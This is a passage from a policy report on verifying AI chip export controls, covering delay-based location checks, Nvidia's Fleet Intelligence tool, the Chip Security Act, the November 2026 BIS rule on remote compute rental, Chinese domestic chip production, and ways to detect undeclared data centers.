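| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby Indonesian islands |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Much of Malaysia and western Indonesia, but not China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Singapore, Shenzhen or anywhere in between |
| No reply | No limit | Anywhere |

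Replies take longer than the formula gives, because cables don't run straight and the chip and the network need time to process the signal. The verifier can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

This is precise enough to tell Singapore from China but not to tell two neighbouring data centers apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Near a border, the check may not show which country a chip is in. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2 ms reply to a landmark there would not rule out a site on the Chinese side.

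Satellite positioning is more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that the signals often cannot get through a data center's walls and that people can fake them. Internet addresses are weak evidence too. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need an export licence for China, at internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that the traffic could have passed through China while the chips were somewhere else.

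### What a late or missing reply means

No signal can travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location, as long as the chip's key is still secret. But signals can be slowed down, so a slow reply is compatible with many locations. For example, a 30 ms reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on an overloaded network. According to AI Frontiers, a state that deliberately delayed its chips' replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. That would be a good reason to make inquiries, but it would not show where the chips were.

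Silence is even harder to interpret, because servers break down and owners switch them off or keep spares in storage. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips abroad, smugglers have taken 500, and 3% of the rest are silent in a given week for innocent reasons. The verifier would see about 3,500 silent chips, of which only one in seven would have been smuggled.

Patterns over time are more informative. A server under repair usually starts responding again within weeks, while a smuggled one does not. If tens of thousands of chips belonging to one customer never responded, as might have happened with Megaspeed's missing 50,000, the verifier would have good reason to visit. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have responded, so regular checks could have alerted the verifier within weeks of delivery. It took about seven months for a US officer to visit.

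A verifier can thus use this method to show that a chip is outside China, but can rarely use it to prove that a chip is in China. That would require the chip to reply quickly to a trusted landmark in or very near China, and whoever bought a smuggled chip has no reason to let it reply. In June 2025, CNAS similarly recommended software that owners could use to prove that a chip was not in China.

### Nvidia's software and the tests on real chips

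In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The system has no satellite receiver and no remote off switch. The data include power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026). They are signed using a certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-center chip.

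The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips to BIS. According to Nvidia, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips by then, though Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked the figure. Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses.

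Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have also successfully demonstrated the delay method on H100 chips, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. A verifier may therefore not need to build its own. But the people who ran the demonstration wanted it to work. A test against an owner who was trying to hide chips would be much better evidence of how the method would perform under an embargo.

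Voltgrid News, citing the technology site Tech Times, says that Nvidia supports the signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence only on its two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The delay method has worked on the older H100, so the obstacle for older chips seems to be Nvidia's software support, not the hardware.

### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares ways to check where exported chips are. It covers physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, including satellite positioning, estimates based on network connections, and delay checks. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.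 Feldgoise summarizes the findings in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

Fleet Intelligence is hard to place on this list because it records network delay but also resembles inventory software, which CSET rejected. How far outsiders could rely on it depends on whether a trusted landmark measures the delay or the customer's own server reports it.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Delay checks detected at least as many as physical inspections in every scenario. The simulations rest on assumptions, and nobody knows how many smuggled chips there are to find, but a result that held in every scenario does not depend on one particular guess. The team still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious chips. It considers the deterrent effect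 on smugglers unknowable.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a different IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper system uses far fewer landmarks or rents them at a much lower price. Even $12.5 million is only half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. The larger expense would probably be the staff to investigate each alert, and AI Frontiers doubts that BIS could keep up without more money and people.

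More landmarks would not solve every problem. A chip in storage cannot respond to the landmarks, and chips already in China belong to people who will not install the software. According to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, the secret key is part of the chip itself, and removing it would take highly specialized tools. But a chip's owner can work on it for as long as they like, and a government can afford better tools than a smuggler. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that an adversary with enough resources could make a chip appear to be somewhere it was allowed to be. The verifier would then receive fast, correctly signed replies and have no reason to investigate.

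Above all, a location check depends on the owner connecting the chip and keeping the software running. An honest cloud company in Malaysia may do this to keep its supplier, but a state under embargo has no such incentive.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026 (El Español, *A la caza del chip de IA*, 2026). That version would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced chips carry a "chip security mechanism" when exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would therefore seem to escape the rule until they are moved or resold.

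The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to Commerce. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and delay checks as the options. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues for keeping the choice open because inspections would suit data centers that have no internet connection for security reasons. However, smugglers have already falsified the kind of evidence that company statements provide.

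According to Transformer, the original bill set a deadline of 180 days after enactment. The committee's version allows Commerce up to a year, so if it became law in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes this delay. It also criticizes the provision for "periodic" audits, because a company that knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits matches the experience in Iraq, where inspectors insisted on arriving without notice.

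By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final package, which had yet to pass. Eastland reports that the text had changed very little and would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because, if Commerce accepted ordinary inventory software, companies could satisfy the law with a method that CSET considers too easy to defeat.

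### The case for the act and the industry's objections

Supporters argue mainly that BIS has too few people to watch the whole trade and needs help deciding where to send them. They add that the method is cheap and reveals little, because a delay check gives the verifier a chip's identity and rough location but no access to its data or computation. Tracking could also help exports. IAPS expects it to reduce the need for bans on whole countries, and AI Frontiers suggests Washington might allow more sales to states with a high risk of smuggling if it could see where the chips went.

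The semiconductor industry has opposed the bill since 2025. In July of that year, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other industry groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full study of their feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026, the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other critics warned that changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. This is a strong objection to a mechanism that needs new hardware, but not to delay checks, which would probably require only a firmware update from Nvidia.

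Nvidia has also played down the need for tracking. Asked about Lava's findings, a spokesperson called smuggling "a nonfactor" and said the diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent", apparently of Nvidia's sales or output. But court cases cover only smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor who once designed chips, says that Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that its representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), he added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs independent support. The H100 demonstration provides some, as does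 Nvidia's decision, less than three weeks later, to make its own tool compulsory for some customers. Both suggest that tracking cooperative owners is feasible, but neither shows that the system would withstand a government trying to deceive it, which is a separate question from the one Foster says he discussed.

Another objection is that foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to an American company and buy from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, instead. Transformer notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale, which limits this risk for now. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and a delay check cannot tell the two apart, but it can help show whether the chip has left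 Singapore.

### China and the backdoor dispute

In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, a concern that Transformer links to the tracking bill. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) and argued that adding either would be a bad idea.

A delay check needs neither of these features, since the chip only has to respond and identify itself. But a foreign owner cannot easily confirm that a firmware update does nothing else, and has reason to be suspicious. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. This shows that the US government was prepared to track chips without telling the buyer, though it does not contradict Nvidia's statement, because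 the devices were in the shipments and not in the chips.

Foster next plans a bill, in 2027, that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. Reuters described an earlier version that would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. Such a rule would be much more effective against smuggling, because it would make a diverted chip unusable, not just reveal that it was missing. It would also give China a stronger argument, because one government could disable another country's data centers by refusing to renew their licences, which is hard to distinguish from a kill switch.

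Fleet Intelligence raises a milder version of the problem. Power use and temperature indicate how hard a chip is working, so Nvidia could use them to learn more than where the chip is. That information would be as useful to a rival's intelligence service as to anyone checking a ban on large training runs. UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, lost much of its support after the United States used the inspectorate's operations for spying.

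### Could a neutral body run the checks?

An embargo on a single target could use a tool that American companies operate, if the other suppliers trusted the results. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, and the main task would be to confirm that chips in third countries stay there. The arrangement would be much less suitable for a treaty that also limited the United States. Nvidia's requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, and China would be unlikely to let a company that answers to the US government check its chips while nobody checked American ones.

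A neutral operator would need landmarks in many countries. It would have to confirm their positions itself and place several in each region, so that a host government could not distort the results by tampering with one. It would also need a registry of every controlled chip, listing its public key, owner and declared location. IAPS recommends combining delay checks with such a registry, which would work rather like the numbered forms that the UN matched for Iraq. Nvidia and its competitors could supply the public keys without revealing the private ones.

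Outsiders would still have to trust chipmakers not to keep copies of the secret keys, because a company with copies could answer on behalf of its chips or help its government do so. The operator would therefore need to observe how the keys are put into the chips at the factory, and experts from both sides would need to be able to read the software. To reassure owners, the software could collect only the data needed to establish which country a chip is in, not its power use or temperature.

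The treaty would also have to specify what happens when a chip stops responding to location checks. The Security Council presumed that any listed item Iraq had failed to report was for a banned purpose. A similar rule could give the chip's owner two weeks to reconnect it or show it to an inspector, after which it would count as diverted. Without such a rule, the owner could claim for months that the chip was in storage while it was being used to train a model elsewhere.

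Any such operator needs lasting political support. If it depended on a yearly mandate from the Security Council, a permanent member could end it with a veto, as Russia did with the panel on North Korea. A system that Nvidia runs for the US government would not face a veto, but the government could lose interest in it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer. A few months later, the US government approved sales of the H200 to China.

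## Compute that a ban on chip imports does not reach

A Chinese company can rent advanced AI chips in another country or buy chips from a Chinese factory. A ban on chip imports stops neither, because no finished chip enters China. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and that these two routes supplied about two thirds of them.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
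|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Press reports and tender documents, plus an allowance for unknown deals |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Bought abroad legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulations based on reported cases |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from the models that Chinese firms train and run, is also 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

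### Training on rented chips

During training, chips constantly exchange results, so they have to be close together, but the customer can be anywhere. A firm in Shanghai can send its data to a data center in Malaysia, start the run remotely and download the finished model. According to the Chinese business magazine Caijing, the Kimi K3 model from the Chinese company Moonshot has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

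Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, but added that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods there.

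*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Each B200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 77 days. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of transmission delays, but that objection is reasonable only for a run spread over distant sites, not for one inside a single data center.

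Until November 2026 such deals were mostly legal. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But in May 2025 BIS called training for Chinese firms in rented data centers a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

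The checks that can expose smuggling do not detect renting. Customs records show a lawful import into Malaysia, an inspector finds the right number of real servers, and a delay check confirms that each chip is where its owner says it is. A finished model also carries no reliable sign of where its developer trained it. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, claimed that Moonshot had trained a model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Caijing reports that BIS then began investigating such rentals, but Moonshot had already released Kimi K3.

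### How much Chinese firms rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported deals. The upper bound is the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, minus those not for rent, including chips set aside for leading US developers. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate. The cloud companies could narrow the range, but they do not publish how much they rent to China, and the four largest American ones did not answer when ChinaTalk asked.

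The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates about 1 million for 2026. Before the US changed its rules, the institute expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. ChinaTalk's and King's figures both draw on reported deals, so their agreement is little evidence about unreported ones. More deals keep emerging. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the British company Nscale had Chinese contracts worth about $3 billion, including 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia for Tencent.

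The tenants of a data center can be hard to identify. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* gives estimates by the investment firm Natixis for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. About 32% of these countries' live data center capacity has known links to China. Natixis could not identify the tenants of almost a third of the capacity, and if all of them were Chinese, the share linked to China would be 63%.

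### The rule of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats large rentals of compute much like exports. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center in any country if it provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to covered firms. A firm is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea.

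TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which makes roughly 15,800 units. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) implies the same figure by equating 790 million units with 50,000 H100s. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

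or about 330 of the faster B200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule thus covers far smaller customers than anyone training a frontier model. It also spares verifiers from having to find out what the chips computed, since they only need to know how much capacity the customer has.

A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting at several sites. It would need at least 14 sites to get 10,000 H100s. But the rule counts linked data centers together if they operate as a single pool, and sites that cooperate on one training run would almost certainly have to be linked. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

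Verifying one exemption does require knowing what the chips are doing. Data centers may supply any amount of compute for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or content for users, if the compute serves no other purpose and the required report is filed online. ByteDance and Alibaba have an obvious lawful use for such systems, but the same chips could train a language model at night, and a customer list would not reveal it.

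### Who can check the customers

The supplier must ask the data center whether Chinese firms directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes such a refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. An operator that doesn't answer can lose its next delivery under either reading. UN panels had no comparable penalty for governments that ignored their letters.

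The operator knows the most, because it has the contracts, the payments and a record of which chips each customer can use. It also has a financial motive to ask customers few questions. Natixis cites a model in which a B200 cluster financed mostly by debt has to be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs.

Tan lists several ways a customer can deceive even an honest operator. It can hide its real owner behind shell companies, disguise its location with a private network, or divide its work among several clusters. Suppose three new companies each rent 700 H100s at a different site. Each operator would see a customer below the limit. Only someone with all three sets of records could notice that the same parent pays the bills, or that the sites exchange large amounts of data.

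BIS could request those records from suppliers and operators, but it already struggles to check where the hardware is. Host governments can more easily visit the data centers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare the imports with the chips listed in rental contracts and investigate any that are missing. The United States has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives Malaysia a reason to investigate but also to report that it found no evasion.

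Operators that already serve Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, as Asian operators looked for American customers. But the price had begun to fall in October, before BIS announced the rule.

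Chinese firms can still rent chips inside the United States, as The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* points out. Selling chips to an American company for domestic use is not an export, so the rule does not cover those chips. The Remote Access Security Act would, but it has waited in the Senate since the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought it lacked the necessary authority. That could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

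The rental routes that remain open may help verification. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suspects that Chinese firms prefer to rent in third countries for this reason. A run on an American company's chips is one of the few that a rival government could monitor in progress. If the United States closes every rental route, some of that work will move to chips in China, where US agencies have no such access.

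### Chips made in China

Huawei dominates Chinese production. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, which together provide about 701,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold about 470,000 chips, but they are much weaker and add only 70,500 H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese output to reach about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and to grow by another 1.3 million in 2027, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. It expects the United States to add more than 50 times as much capacity as China that year.

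The main bottleneck in China's own chip production is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. ServerNews cites Epoch AI's estimate that, partly because of a shortage of this memory, Huawei's 2026 chips will together have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships that year. Chipmaking machines are another limit. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and it cannot sell China the best ones. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% of similar chips made by TSMC in Taiwan.

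Some of Huawei's chips contain silicon made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for Huawei shell companies after the controls began. TSMC had officially made such chips for another Chinese firm, Sophgo, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in the Ascend 910B. TSMC says it has complied with all regulations. Since a 910C contains two dies, the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would have needed about 1.9 million dies. TSMC could in principle have supplied all of them, so Huawei's past sales are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

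### What factories and machine sales reveal

An outsider can estimate production from the number of silicon wafers a factory processes:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work

Suppose a factory processes 5,000 wafers a month for AI chips, with 80 dies on each. If 30% of the dies work, it gets 120,000 good dies a month, enough for 60,000 two-die chips. If 50% work, it gets enough for 100,000 chips. But if Huawei has memory for only 40,000 chips a month, it can finish only 40,000 in either case, and an estimate based on the factory alone would be too high.

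Toolmakers' sales records show roughly how many wafers a factory could process, which sets an upper limit on its output. They do not show which chips the factory makes, and SMIC makes phone processors for Huawei as well as AI chips. Satellite images have the same weakness. Chinese chip companies that sell shares to the public have to publish some of their sales, and ChinaTalk expects more to do so. A government that wanted to conceal production could stop companies from publishing these figures.

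Chips are also hard to count after they are installed. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological programme largely because a foreign company could tell them what it had sold. A chip from a Chinese factory has no foreign seller, no customs entry and no secret key that an outside verifier could use to locate it. The only foreign companies that could still give similar evidence are those that supply memory, machines and spare parts, and there will be fewer of them as China makes more of these goods itself.

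### Binding allied suppliers

The Match Act is meant to stop US allies from selling chipmaking machines to China. Congress cannot legislate for the Netherlands or Japan, so if negotiations fail, the act would rely on US controls over foreign toolmakers. These companies have good reason to obey, since they need American parts and customers. But a reluctant government could leave the checking to them, as Washington left much of the checking on servers to Supermicro. According to The Korea Times, the Trump administration had offered technical comments on the bill by mid-November 2026 but had not endorsed it.

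A ban on chipmaking tools would probably slow Chinese production, but it could also reduce what outsiders know about it. SANA quotes the researcher Tim Fist as saying that Chinese factories depend on foreign maintenance and spare parts for some of their machines. Each order for parts is a clue to how heavily a factory is using those machines. If the ban extended to servicing, toolmakers would lose the information they get from these orders and from their engineers' visits.

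### Do embargoes speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the share had fallen to 50%. Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and Huawei says its Ascend 960DT, designed for training, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Tan adds that cutting off rentals would give China more reason to do so, and that the United States can use that leverage only once.

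China's drive to make its own chips began before the embargo. Its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness, five years before the first US limits on AI chips. A ban on chips raises demand for Huawei's products, but the limits on chipmaking machines and memory restrict supply. Blablová and Rahman found that the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025, but they still expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade. Huawei's output in 2026 supports that forecast. On present evidence, the controls have kept China well behind in the quantity of compute, though nobody knows how much Huawei would have sold if Nvidia had been free to compete.

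The lag in models is much smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes this short lag partly to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

Even a state that is far behind can break a fixed limit on training. By ChinaTalk's conversion, about 13,000 Ascend 910Cs match 10,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. Huawei's chips tend to work less efficiently in large groups, so the run might take longer. But the run would need only 2% of the 910Cs that ChinaTalk counted, and no foreign seller, customs office or landlord would have any record of them.

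## Finding data centers that a state has not declared

A data center full of domestic chips leaves few traces in foreign sales records, but it still needs a building, electricity, cooling and staff, which outsiders can look for without the state's permission. Judging by the public evidence, they would probably find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents but could easily miss one with 1,000.

### Satellite and infrared images

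The best public test of a remote search is Epoch AI's map of large AI data centers. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the first version, which covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. The current version, *Data centers*, covers 99 sites. According to its *Methodology*, the map included 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

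Epoch's analysts usually start with a news story, company announcement or social media post that names a town or county, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans requires a resolution of 30 cm or better.

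Chips turn their electricity into heat, so a site's fans and other cooling equipment indicate how much power it can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Most estimates are less precise, and Epoch expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

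Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits, so the 46% is weak evidence of how well the same search would work against a secretive state. A study of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is a better guide. Epoch estimates the site's capacity at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Outsiders can thus measure a site of this size in China, though finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one.

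Small sites are much harder to recognize. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software identified every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. They attribute the difference to cooling. A 10 MW site needs large equipment that looks out of place on a small building, whereas the chillers of a 1 MW site resemble those of a hospital or hotel.

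According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the four proposed AI agreements that limit training compute set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The table shows the smallest site that could reach each limit in a year, at the speed and power per chip assumed earlier.

| Limit on training | H100s needed for a one-year run | Power | Usual cooling at about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 110 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
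| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 11 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 1.1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.11 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites could therefore help to verify a limit of 10^27, but would be barely useful at 10^26 and contribute little below that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this estimate rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

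Infrared images show heat, so they can reveal whether a finished building is in use. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider them particularly promising for concealed sites because the heat is hard to mask. The satellite company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that these images show when a data center starts operating, but SatVu has a commercial interest in the claim, which concerns sites whose location the customer already knows. The images also do not show what is producing the heat, and SatVu offers the same images for monitoring steel and cement works.

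### Electricity and purchases

Data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst could look for this pattern in a utility's records, but a state that is hiding a site will not hand them over, so other governments would have to obtain them by espionage.

Even complete records would produce many false leads. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, some as large as 500 MW. Ordinary data centers would produce more false leads, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center electricity in 2024. A site with 5,000 H100s would not stand out on a national grid, because it needs only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

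Purchases can reveal a site before it opens. Customs records may show a state importing far more chips or other critical parts than its declared sites need. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual payments for AI hardware, and cite a bribery case in which one bank's report led investigators to more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. A foreign supplier may also know more about a secret programme than inspectors do, as in Iraq.

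This source misses anything the state makes itself or the paperwork describes badly. For example, the restricted Nvidia chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities came bundled in multimillion-dollar contracts, through companies without the relevant credentials.

### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that verifiers should track chips first and buildings second. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They give three reasons:

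- A state that already has the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them, and several such sites could work on one training run.
- Most data centers contain no AI chips, and some run a government's classified networks. A state would resist inspections of these, and the inspectors would learn little about AI.
- Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, whereas about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW.

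They would still monitor data centers, but as the less reliable of the two methods.

In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, verifiers would record each chip when the factory makes it and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If 100,000 chips left the packaging plant and only 98,000 arrived, verifiers would know, without searching any buildings, that 2,000 were missing. The IAEA used the same reasoning when it counted Iran's centrifuge rotors. But the count requires access to every factory, and a state with its own chip industry could refuse it, as Iran did with its centrifuge workshops.

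Chips made before an agreement are the hardest to account for because nobody tracked them from the factory. The initial inventory would depend on owners' declarations and old sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of small firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner does not establish where the chip is, though, and the company may have resold or scrapped it.

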